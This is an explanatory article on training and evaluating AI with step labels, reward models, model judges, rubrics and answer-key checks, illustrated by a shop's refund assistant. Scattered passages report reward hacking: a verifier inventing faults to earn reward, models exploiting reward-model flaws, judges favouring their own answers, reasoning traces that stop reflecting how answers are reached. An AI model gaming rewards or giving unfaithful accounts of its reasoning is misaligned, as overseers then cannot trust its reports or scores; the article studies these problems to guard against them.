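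To test the reward models, the researchers generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems and used each reward model to select one solution per problem. The process reward model selected a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, well ahead of both the outcome-trained model and a majority vote. (Using the lowest step score instead of the product of the step scores gave 77.6%.) The researchers also tested the models on 234 questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics. These came from exams published after the training data had been collected, which makes this one of the better tests on unseen tasks. The process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome-trained model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

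#### Showing people convincing wrong answers

Lightman and colleagues also selected which solutions labellers would review. A reward model learns very little from a solution with a blunder in its first line, so they looked for solutions that the current reward model rated highly but whose final answer was wrong. Each of these necessarily contained a mistake that the reward model had missed, and the labeller's job was to find it.

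They estimate that choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random, so 1,000 well-chosen solutions would be as useful as about 2,600 random ones. The figure comes from a smaller simulation in which their large reward model replaced the labellers, because paying people to label solutions chosen both ways would have cost too much. In the simulation, retraining the selection model between rounds was unstable and brought no benefit.

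The shop could use the same method by reading refunds that its judge passed but whose amount doesn't match the answer key. Some of these mismatches will be due to mistakes in the key.

#### Why the verdicts differ

The most likely reason is that Lightman and colleagues had about eighty times as many step labels. They also ran a controlled version with smaller models, using the same training solutions and changing only the type of label. Step labels gave better results at every dataset size. But a small set with step labels did about as well as a large set with answer labels, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues had made. Their process reward model learned from 1,560 solutions, while the outcome-trained one had 96 attempts at each training problem, which a program could mark for free.

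The choice of problems probably matters too. The solutions that Uesato's annotators labelled averaged about six steps, so a wrong final answer already narrows down where the mistake is. Lightman and colleagues point out that most attempts at hard problems contain an error somewhere, so marking another one wrong gives the reward model very little information.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues used reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Their experiment therefore can't show that step labels improve that model's reasoning.

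### Step labels without people

Most teams can't afford 800,000 human labels. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) calculates labels instead. A model continues from each step several times, and the step's label depends on how many continuations reach the known answer. If 6 of 8 do, the soft label is 0.75. The hard label is "good", because one success is enough.

The count measures how promising a step is, so a false step can still get a high count. Suppose the assistant writes that the headphones arrived 20 days ago, when they actually arrived 24 days ago. Both dates fall within the 30-day window, so most continuations could still end in the right refund. If 6 of 8 do, the false step goes into the training data as a good one.

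The hard label marks a step as good if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer, so more continuations can make the label worse. If a model recovers from a certain wrong step one time in ten, the chance that the step is labeled good is 34% with four continuations (1 − 0.9⁴) and 57% with eight. The opposite mistake happens on difficult problems. If a model finishes correctly only one time in ten even from a sound step, all eight continuations fail 43% of the time, and the step is labeled wrong.

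Wang and colleagues checked their labels against 160 GSM8K steps that they had marked by hand. With four continuations, the hard labels matched theirs 86% of the time, and agreement fell as they added more continuations. The sample was small and the problems were easy, but the labels were good enough to train on. Reinforcement learning with the resulting process reward model raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. An outcome-trained reward model raised accuracy to 81.8% on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH.

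In the same experiments, using the reward model to choose among the improved model's MATH solutions after that training gave 41.1% accuracy, while a majority vote gave 42.3%. Wang and colleagues think the reward model was no longer strong enough to supervise the better model.

### Human, judge and continuation labels compared

Wang and colleagues also reported that their automatic labels worked better than PRM800K for choosing MATH solutions. Their dataset was four times as large, and its solutions came from the kind of model they were testing, while PRM800K's came from GPT-4. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba made a fuller comparison in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained reward models from the same 7-billion-weight base on labels from continuations, a model judge and people, and tested each in two ways.

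One test was to choose the best of eight solutions, graded by whether the chosen solution's final answer was correct. The other was *ProcessBench* (2024), in which a model must find the earliest wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. It has 3,400 cases, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), and people marked the errors. A step counts as wrong if it miscalculates, draws an invalid conclusion, misunderstands a concept or leaves out a necessary justification. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a model that approves everything gets zero.

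| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Finding the first error (F1) | Best of eight, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations, Alibaba's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were by far the best for finding errors, even with the least data. For choosing solutions, they did worse than Alibaba's continuation labels, but all four results were within two points of each other, and a simple majority vote scored higher than all of them, at 66.2%.

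The order changes because the second test looks only at final answers. Zhang and colleagues read a sample of right-answer solutions by hand and found faulty steps in a substantial share of them, with a larger share on harder problems. The test can penalize a reward model that detects such a fault and marks the solution down, but not one that misses it. ProcessBench includes 259 solutions with a right answer but a wrong step for olympiad-level problems from a set called Omni-MATH. The model trained on people's labels found the error in 28.2% of them, compared with 1.2% for the one trained on Math-Shepherd's data. Wang and colleagues had also marked only final answers, which explains how they could find automatic labels superior.

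PRM800K consists largely of convincing wrong solutions, so some of its advantage in this comparison may come from the choice of solutions rather than from the human labels.

Zhang and colleagues tried requiring more than one successful continuation before calling a step good, but results got worse the more successes they required, perhaps because continuations from sound steps on hard problems fail so often. It worked better to keep a solution only if the judge and the continuations agreed on where the first error was. This filter kept about 40% of the data, and training on it did about as well as training on the judge's labels for all of it. Human labels were the best of the unfiltered sets, but a large automatic set filtered this way beat them. The finished 7-billion-parameter model, trained on the filtered set with no human step labels, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, against 56.5 for a model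 trained on the human labels in PRM800K.

Continuation scores also need to be combined differently, because each one already estimates the chance of finishing correctly from that point. If three steps in a row score 0.75, the estimate after the third is 0.75, and multiplying them would give a misleading 0.42. Zhang and colleagues recommend using only the last score.

Later work has made automatic labels faster to produce and less noisy. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) replaces the repeated continuations with the model's own probability estimates and reports using over 80% less time and computation. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) corrects noisy labels during training and reports that F1 for judging steps rises by up to 27 points.

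### Step labels in the age of final-answer training

Many reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, now learn mostly from automatically checked answers, without step labels, so these labels may no longer be worth paying for. One argument against them is that training on outcomes may teach models to check steps anyway. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model only for correctly judging whether a whole solution is right, and finds that it also gets better at judging single steps. This fits what Uesato and colleagues saw in their outcome-trained reward model.

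But good answers don't guarantee good reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models on final answers in 40 kinds of puzzle. Before and after training, they tested whether the model used its reasoning by cutting the trace short at many points, forcing an answer and checking whether it changed. They also tested whether a reader could use the reasoning by giving the trace, with the answer removed, to another model and checking whether it reached the same answer with and without seeing the question.

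Accuracy rose, but in the main model the first measure fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second on 17. On tasks where both ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. A model may be able to solve these tasks without writing anything down, so this doesn't show that written reasoning is useless on hard problems. The remedy most relevant to anyone who has reviews is fine-tuning on a small set of good traces before the reinforcement learning, which raised both measures substantially. Rewarding the two measures directly also worked and didn't require such traces.

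Checking the steps during training can also improve the answers. *PRIME* (2026) compares a reward for the final answer alone with one that also requires sound reasoning. Requiring sound reasoning raised average accuracy on a set of hard tests from 37.1% to 41.7% for an 8-billion-weight model, and from 43.2% to 47.1% for a 14-billion-weight model. A model checked the steps, so this is evidence for checking steps but not for paying people to do it. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on a process reward model's scores can learn to exploit the reward model's faults.

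Human step labels are harder to replace for testing. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians mark 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by leading models to recent olympiad-level problems. Most of the problems asked for a proof or something else that can't be checked against an answer key. The work took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes a step. Alibaba's largest process reward model scored 37.3 at finding the first error, compared with 78.3 on the same task in ProcessBench. Weaker checkers approved nearly every step. GPT-5, the best general model tested, judged single steps with 86.5% accuracy, averaged over right and wrong steps, while Alibaba's model reached 55.8%. These models are old now, but their ProcessBench results had not revealed the drop, and finding it required new human labels.

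People still label training data, but they label less of it and choose it more carefully. For *OPV*, Wu and colleagues had a model condense each long trace to the steps that mattered. Their checker then judged each condensed solution several times. Experts reviewed the solutions on which its verdicts disagreed most, marking the first wrong step and explaining the error. Several rounds of this produced more than 40,000 expert labels. On the team's own test set, the resulting 32-billion-parameter checker reached an F1 of 83.1 at telling faulty solutions from sound ones, compared with 76.3 for the much larger Qwen3-Max-Preview. On ProcessBench it did no better than the best large models, so part of its lead on the team's test set may come from learning the marking habits of the same experts.

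DeepSeek handed more of the reviewing to models. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) set out to train a model to write proofs, which often have no final answer to check. Experts scored whole proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and a verifier learned to predict the scores. But the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it invented the faults it reported. The experts therefore graded its criticisms as well, and a second model learned from those grades to check whether each reported fault was real.

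After that, the two models could label new proofs together. They analysed each proof many times and counted a fault only if most of the checks confirmed it. Doubtful proofs could be dropped or sent to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment. The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result. People labelled the criticisms rather than single steps, but the criticisms carried much the same information.

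A shop that marks the first wrong step in each bad refund already has step labels, with little extra work. A few hundred labels are enough to measure how often a general model, when asked to find the mistake in a refund, picks the step the owner marked, but they are too few to train a process reward model.

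## Replacing reviewers with a model and checking its verdicts

An automatic judge can read 4,000 refunds a week, which is more than the shop's two reviewers can manage. The simplest judge is a general language model with a prompt that explains what to look for. Unlike a reward model, it needs no training, so a few hundred labels are enough, most of them for measuring how often the judge is wrong.

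*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of model judges, describes judges that compare two answers and judges that score one answer at a time. Scoring one at a time can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when the judge model changes. Comparing answers catches more of these differences, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. The shop's reviewers already mark each refund pass or fail, a scale that also suits a model judge. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that with two-level scores even a weak judge can reveal which models are better, under mild assumptions. With three or more levels, the true ranking may be impossible to recover.

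### Building the judge

The usual recipe, as the blog post *llm judges arent the shortcut you think* (2025) describes it for search engines, is to start with human labels, write a prompt that approximates them, and apply the prompt to data nobody has labelled. For the shop, that could mean the following (the quantities are invented):

1. Write the prompt from reviewed examples. It contains the guidelines, the owner's rulings on borderline cases, and about ten labelled refunds with the reviewers' reasons.
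2. Tune it on 150 other labelled refunds. The team runs the judge, reads every disagreement, changes the prompt and runs it again.
3. Freeze the prompt and measure the judge on 300 refunds that played no part in the first two steps.
4. Measure again when the judge, the assistant or the task changes.

Reading the disagreements between the judge and the reviewers is the useful part of the tuning. Some are reviewers' mistakes, and the team corrects the label. Others show what the judge's prompt lacks. For example, the judge might pass the $72 headphones refund because the assistant quoted the fee clause accurately. The team could then tell the judge to work out the refund from the order, the policy and the customer's message before it reads the reply, as the human reviewers do.

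Refining the prompt eventually stops helping. In *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), a model judged whether job adverts asked for communication skills. The prompt specified that a single mention of mentoring counted only if the advert elaborated on it or gave other cues. Even after careful refinement, the model applied such detailed rules inconsistently. The paper recommends that people check the cases the model marks as borderline.

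The labels also have to come from people. In one test suite in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts had scored only 15 of the 54 code samples, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The agreement figures for that suite therefore mostly compare one model with another, which the paper calls a real weakness.

### Two error rates

Suppose the shop has 10,000 refunds from the weeks before Christmas. The judge scores all of them, and reviewers label a random 300:

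| | Reviewers pass | Reviewers fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 216 | 30 | 246 |
| Judge fails | 9 | 45 | 54 |
| Total | 225 | 75 | 300 |

The judge agrees with the reviewers on 261 of 300 refunds, or 87%. A judge that passed everything would agree with them on 75%, so the separate rates for good and bad refunds matter more. The judge passes 216 of the 225 good refunds (96%) and fails 45 of the 75 bad ones (60%). The second rate is less certain because it is based on only 75 refunds, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 70%.

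*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge can often agree with the truth even when its verdicts contain no information. If an assistant gets 90% of its outputs right, a judge that passes a random 90% of them without reading any will estimate the assistant's accuracy correctly and agree with the truth 82% of the time. A better measure is the average of the share of good outputs the judge passes and the share of bad outputs it fails. The random judge scores 50% on this measure, because it passes 90% of good outputs and fails 10% of bad ones, while the shop's judge scores 78%.

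If the same rates hold for all 10,000 refunds, 2,500 of them are wrong. The judge flags 1,800 refunds, of which 1,500 are wrong and 300 are fine, so the flagged refunds are useful for staff to review. But staff who review only those will miss the other 1,000 wrong refunds, which are among the 8,200 that the judge passed.

### Correcting the judge's average

The judge passes 82% of the 10,000 refunds. On the 300 that people also labelled, it wrongly passed 10% and wrongly failed 3%, so it overstated the pass rate by 7 points. Subtracting those 7 points gives a corrected pass rate of 75%.

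This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It combines many cheap predictions with a few reliable labels, and it makes no assumptions about the model that produced the predictions. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, then

corrected rate = judge's average on all outputs + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the labelled outputs

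= 0.82 + (0.03 − 0.10) = 0.75

Using the judge's verdicts on the full set guards against an unlucky sample. It made no difference to the estimate here, because the reviewers also passed 75% of the 300. But suppose the 300 had happened to include more easy refunds, so that the reviewers passed 78% and the judge passed 85%. The human labels alone would then give 78%. The judge passed only 82% of the full set, which suggests that the sample was easier than usual. Subtracting the 7-point gap between the judge and the reviewers still gives a corrected rate of 82 − 7 = 75%.

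The 95% margin of error shows how much this helps:

- with the judge: 1.96 × √(0.1476/10,000 + 0.1251/300) ≈ 4.1 points
- with the 300 human labels alone: 1.96 × √(0.1875/300) ≈ 4.9 points

The numerators are variances, which measure how much a quantity differs from one refund to the next. The variance is 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.1476 for the judge's verdicts, 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 for the human labels, and 0.10 + 0.03 − 0.07² = 0.1251 for the difference between the two. The correction helps because the difference varies less than the human labels do.

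Without the judge, reviewers would need about 434 labels to get the same margin of error of 4.1 points, or about 134 more than the 300 they provided. Having the judge score more refunds would hardly help. Even with a million verdicts, the margin would be 4.0 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 300 human labels.

With a poor judge, this correction makes the estimate worse. If the judge had wrongly passed 15% and wrongly failed 10%, the margin would be about 5.7 points, and the shop would do better to ignore it. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes the remedy, a weight λ on the judge's verdicts:

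corrected rate = λ × judge's average on the unlabelled outputs + average of (human label − λ × judge's verdict) on the labelled outputs

With λ = 0 the formula uses only the human labels, and with λ = 1 it gives the correction above. The estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, and with a well-chosen λ it is never less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. In the example the best value is about 0.69, which brings the margin down to 3.8 points. Without the judge, it would take about 490 human labels instead of 300 to get the same margin.

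The labelled outputs must be a random sample of the ones the judge scored. If the reviewers had labelled only refunds that the judge flagged, the only mistake they could have found was the judge failing a good refund, which it did in 9 of 54 cases. The formula would then have added 17 points and given a pass rate of about 99%.

The method also assumes that the human labels are correct. If both reviewers believe that the electronics fee applies to phone cases, the corrected rate will include their mistake, and the margin of error won't account for it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) questions whether human annotations are always reliable enough to serve as ground truth, and notes that judges fine-tuned on human labels inherit their biases and inconsistencies. This is a reason for the reviewers to take the most care with these 300 labels, though it doesn't give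 the shop a better standard to compare the judge with.

### After the assistant changes

Suppose the shop improves the assistant until 95% of its refunds are right, and the judge still passes 96% of the good refunds and fails 60% of the bad ones. Its pass rate will be

0.96 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 ≈ 93%

The judge overstated the old assistant's score by 7 points but understates the new one's by 2, so the measured improvement is 11 points when the real one is 20. The error changed direction because the old assistant made many bad refunds that the judge could pass by mistake, whereas the new one makes mostly good refunds, which the judge can only get wrong by failing them. If the shop subtracted last month's 7 points from the new score, it would get 86%, when the true score is 95%.

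Working from the two rates avoids this. The judge's pass rate is 40% plus 0.56 times the true rate, so a judge pass rate of 93.2% corresponds to a true rate of 95%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly builds these rates into the estimate and allows them to differ between kinds of output. As long as the rates stay the same, the judge will rank assistants correctly, because a better assistant always gets a higher score.

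But the rates often depend on which model is being judged. In an extreme example from Dorner and colleagues, a judge's answers to a set of two-choice questions serve as the key for several better models, each of which gets every question right that the judge got right. The models can differ only on questions where the key is wrong, so a model loses a point for each extra correct answer, and the best model comes last. A milder version of this happened on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama 3 70B gets 79% of MMLU right, and using its answers as the key ranked the ten leading models of mid-2024 badly out of order.

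In the worst case, a judge that is right 87% of the time for every model can reliably rank two models only if their true scores differ by more than 26 points. To separate models two points apart, it would have to be right 99% of the time. A judge whose errors are random does far better. In one experiment, a judge that was right only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random kept the ranking almost intact. For a team comparing versions of an assistant, the number of mistakes the judge makes therefore matters less than whether they favour one version.

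How much the team has to redo depends on what changed. If the company behind the judge model releases a new version, the shop can test it on the same 300 refunds, because their labels are still valid. If the assistant changes, the reviewers have to label new refunds, because the old ones no longer represent its work. A new policy or product line can also make the old labels wrong. Fine-tuned judges have a similar problem, because they learn from the outputs of particular models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* that teams often prefer these judges because a small fine-tuned model can beat a large one that is only prompted, but that the standard way of testing them overlooks this kind of problem.

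### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues also prove that there is a ceiling on what a judge can save. If it is no more accurate than the model it scores, it can at best halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision, however many outputs it scores. The theorem has four conditions:

- The human labels and the judge's verdicts are both yes or no. (A second version covers judges that give a probability, but only for the weighted correction described above.)
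- The outputs that people label are a random sample.
- The method of estimation is right on average, and it uses only the labels and verdicts, without modelling which inputs are harder.
- The judge agrees with the ground truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model gets its outputs right.

The proof has two steps. The first shows that no method meeting these conditions can beat the weighted correction. Its saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the human labels:

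labels needed without the judge ÷ labels needed with it ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

The second step shows that under the last condition ρ² can't exceed one half, so the ratio is at most 2. Dorner and colleagues show this by using calculus to find the highest correlation among all permitted combinations of the two error rates. The combination that comes closest to the limit also explains it. Suppose an assistant gets 10 refunds in 1,000 wrong. A judge that is no more accurate makes at least 10 mistakes. The most useful judge of that kind catches all 10 wrong refunds and raises 10 false alarms. Every refund it passes is correct, but only half the refunds it flags are wrong.

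Without the judge's verdicts, the variance of the labels is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. With them, only the 2% of refunds with a flag are still uncertain. Their variance is the maximum possible, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the remaining variance across all refunds is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, about half the original. Because the number of labels needed is proportional to the variance, people still have to supply about half of them.

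The conditions don't all hold for the shop's Christmas refunds, because the judge is more accurate than the assistant. The judge agrees with the reviewers 87% of the time, while the assistant is right only 75% of the time. Dorner and colleagues prove a looser limit for such cases. The judge's error rate of 13% is 0.52 times the assistant's 25%, so the limit rises from 2 to 2 ÷ 0.52, or about 3.8. The actual saving is much smaller, because the squared correlation in the example is about 0.40. At that correlation, the judge can increase the effective number of human labels by a factor of at most 1.66.

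The improved assistant does meet the conditions, because it gets 95% of refunds right and the judge is right only 94% of the time. The factor is now at most 1.3. The judge is as accurate as before, but most of its flags are now false alarms.

Real judges also reduced the number of human labels needed by less than a factor of two on MMLU and in comparisons of chatbot answers from the MT-Bench test, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the model it scored. The only exception was when flagship models from 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. Earlier studies that used the correction rarely gained the equivalent of 50% more labels, and never as much as 100% more.

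A team can sometimes get round the limit. The limit is based on comparing the judge's accuracy with the assistant's, which is fair only when judging is about as hard as doing the task. Checking that a refund matches a known $80, for example, is much easier than deciding what to refund. A team may also have enough data to train a specialised judge, or may be using a much stronger model to judge a small, cheap assistant. Dividing the outputs into groups and correcting each group separately rarely helped beyond the limit. When Dorner and colleagues split MMLU into its 57 subjects and had Claude judge the weaker GPT-4, the factor exceeded two in only six subjects.

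The theorem applies to any cheap scorer, including poorly instructed crowd workers, but it covers only the estimate of an average. The judge can still be useful for finding refunds to review, since most of the 1,800 it flagged need attention.

### Questions the judge can't answer

A judge usually has to recognise that an answer is wrong to fail it. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when it doesn't. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions, such as how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts, with full reference answers. Each question took about an hour to write, clean up and verify. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and collected 1,200 answers from six models. Three people marked each answer, counting it as wrong if any part was wrong. The analysis leaves out the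 14% of answers on which the markers reached no verdict.

Five of the six models also served as judges. They marked the answers with no reference answer, with one they had written themselves, or with one written by a person. This is how well two of them agreed with the human markers, measured by Cohen's kappa:

| Judge | Could it answer the question itself? | No reference | Its own answer | Human answer |
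|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

The margins of error are as wide as 0.14, so small differences mean little. But on questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, its verdicts were barely better than chance without a reference answer and good with a correct one. The much smaller Qwen model with a reference judged answers to these questions better than GPT-4o did without one.

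A wrong reference answer can be worse than none. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average agreement across the judges was 0.46 without a reference, 0.50 with an answer to an unrelated question, and 0.21 with an answer the researchers had edited to be wrong. Judges sometimes noticed the error and overruled the reference, but the shop can't count on that if its answer key says $72. MT-Bench supplies 40 reference answers, all written by GPT-4, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of them were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

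The references don't have to be written by people, as long as people check them. On the same set of questions, GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed as correct gave an agreement of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for human-written ones. That makes references cheaper, since an expert can approve a good draft faster than they can write one. (Krumdick and colleagues warn that when a model judges with its own answer as the reference, it favours its own outputs even more.)

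The judges in this study date from 2024, and current models would answer many more of the finance questions correctly. But a team using the latest model as an assistant is likely to give it harder questions. The shop can test its judge at little cost by asking it to work out the refunds for the labelled cases without seeing the assistant's replies. Where the judge gets the amount wrong, its verdicts need a reference answer or a human reviewer.

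Some questions have no reference answer that a grading model could check against. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Another model graded the exam, and its marks differed substantially from those of the examining committee, whose members included judges.

### Favouring its own output

A judge that makes the same mistakes as the assistant tends to accept them as correct. Krumdick and colleagues found that models wrongly passed their own incorrect answers more often than those of other models, whatever reference answer they were given, if any. The gap was particularly large when the judge had no reference or used its own answer as the reference, and smaller when a human wrote the reference.

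Greater capability doesn't seem to reduce a model's preference for its own output and can strengthen it, according to a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

Even the best models still fall short on much real work, and a model that marked its own work generously could hide this. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff do, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and holds them to the standards it expects of people. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a round with six models and 11 tasks. The leading models averaged 65%, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index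 of AI capabilities.

Using a judge and an assistant from different companies should reduce the number of mistakes they share, but it won't remove the biases that judges have in common. Judges tend to favour longer answers, answers with lists and, when comparing two answers, the one in a certain position.

Position bias is the easiest of these to deal with. Krumdick and colleagues ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and counted a tie if the verdict changed. Repeating a comparison also shows how stable the verdict is. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini reversed 8% of its verdicts when its settings allowed some randomness.

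Correcting for length is harder, because longer answers are sometimes better. The same paper tried to remove the effect of length from judges' rankings. On a collection of news summaries, people also gave longer ones higher scores (a correlation of 0.79), and the adjustment made it harder to pick out the best. It helped only on a test where the judge favoured longer answers and people didn't. Before penalising long replies, the shop should check whether its reviewers also pass them more often. If they do, the extra sentences may contain information customers need, such as when the money will arrive.

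Nobody can list all of a judge's biases in advance. However, comparing its verdicts with human labels on a random sample, separately for each version of the assistant, shows how those biases affect the average verdict, even if their cause is unknown.

### Experts write the criteria and a model applies them

A team can have experts list what a good answer to each question must contain, then ask the judge only whether an answer meets those criteria, rather than whether it is good. Each criterion serves as a small reference answer, so a model can check whether a reply mentions a warranty even if it would have left the warranty out of its own answer.

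HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, does this on a large scale for medical advice. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar test for Chinese medical language models and compares the two, 262 physicians wrote the rubrics for 5,000 conversations. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion describes one thing, such as a fact the answer should include or a point at which it should send the patient to a doctor. Each criterion is worth a set number of points, which can be negative, and GPT-4.1 decides whether the answer meets it. OpenAI later checked GPT-4.1's verdicts against the physicians'.

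A rubric for the headphones refund might look like this (the points are invented):

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Refunds $80 | +5 |
| Acknowledges the reported crackle | +3 |
| Says when the money will arrive | +2 |
| States a policy the shop doesn't have | −4 |

The physicians' criteria can be reused to score any number of models, and a grading model can apply them overnight. A reader can also see why an answer lost points, which a bare "fail" doesn't show.

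The drawback of adding up points, as HealthBench does, is that strengths can make up for weaknesses. A courteous reply that wrongly refunds $72 but acknowledges the crackle and gives a date earns 5 of the 10 points, the same as a curt reply that refunds the right amount. *ClinConsensus* instead sets a threshold for how much of the rubric an answer has to cover. For refunds, the owner could make the right amount a condition of passing and use the other criteria to compare replies that meet it.

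Both tests still depend on the grader. *ClinConsensus* uses two graders, GPT-5.1 and a small model that physicians supervised. It also notes that HealthBench's conversations are largely model-generated, so a model that scores well there may not do as well on messages from real patients.

The experts can also leave criteria out of a rubric, because reviewers tend to discover their criteria as they read outputs. An answer can therefore meet every criterion and still contain a dangerous sentence that nobody expected. If a team uses the scores as a reward in training, the model may learn to satisfy the wording of each criterion and neglect everything else. People may notice these problems if they read some complete answers without the rubric.

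Models can also help write the criteria once people have started them. *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, a researcher's overview, warns against letting people approve a model's suggestions without scrutiny and proposes that people take the first step and AI extend their work. The owner could write the criteria for twenty refunds by hand, have a model draft them for the next two hundred, and edit the drafts.

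The shop can then check the judge one criterion at a time. Suppose the judge agrees with the reviewers about the amount on 99% of refunds, about the date on 95%, and about whether the reply acknowledged the fault on only 70%. The owner can leave the first two criteria to the judge and have a person mark the third until clearer wording makes the judge and the reviewers agree more often.

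## Feedback from tests, answer keys and proof checkers

A few lines of code can check whether the assistant refunded the $80, so that line of the shop's rubric hardly needs a language model. Code can also check a sum with a known answer, a program that comes with tests, or a proof written in a language that a computer can check. For such work, there is a strong argument for automating the feedback, with no human judging after setup.

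Much of the argument for automatic checking is that it saves human time. The run that produced R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1*, had 10,400 training steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million outputs to mark in total. A person who took one minute over each would need about 44 years of full-time work, while a program can compare a number with an answer key in almost no computing time.

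A checker is also consistent. The shop's two reviewers disagreed about 30 of their 200 shared refunds, but a program that compares two amounts returns the same result every time, however confident the assistant's reply sounds. A checker can also confirm work that no reviewer can follow, which matters more as models improve.

### One round of training

Suppose the shop trains the assistant on 2,000 old refunds for which the owner has decided the correct amount (the numbers are invented). The assistant attempts the headphones refund 16 times. In 4 attempts it treats the crackle as a fault and refunds $80, which is correct, and in the other 12 it refunds $72. The checker compares each amount with the answer key, and the training algorithm makes the 4 correct attempts more likely. The slightly changed assistant then moves on to the next refund.

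Attempts in which the model looks for reported faults earn the reward more often, so over thousands of rounds it comes to look for them more often without being told to.

The model learns nothing when all 16 attempts get the same mark, so a closed loop needs a steady supply of problems that the model sometimes gets right. If it has a 10% chance of solving a problem, all 16 attempts will fail about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶). If the chance is 1%, the figure is about 85%.

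### What DeepSeek-R1 did without people, and with them

R1-Zero's training gave equal weight to two rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for following the set format, and included no examples of good reasoning.

As the model's accuracy rose during training, its traces grew much longer. It began to check its own work and to try other approaches when one failed. In one trace from partway through training, the model stops in the middle of an algebra problem, generates the phrase "aha moment" and goes back over the equation step by step. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised its final score on the AIME competition from 77.9% to 86.7%. Both scores are well above the average human competitor's.

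DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models here both because of reward hacking and because retraining one, which an answer key doesn't require when the assistant improves, takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, though, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. Neither fault lowered its rule-based reward, which depended only on the final answer and the format. DeepSeek-AI went back to human judgment to make its next model, R1, more appealing to use. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style, and the company fine-tuned R1 on thousands of such examples before any reinforcement learning. It also added a reward for the proportion of words in the right language, which made the traces easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance.

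R1's training did use reward models for general requests. DeepSeek-AI trained the safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, similarly explains that rule-based rewards come first, while the reasoning skills are still fragile, and learned rewards are added once those skills are established.

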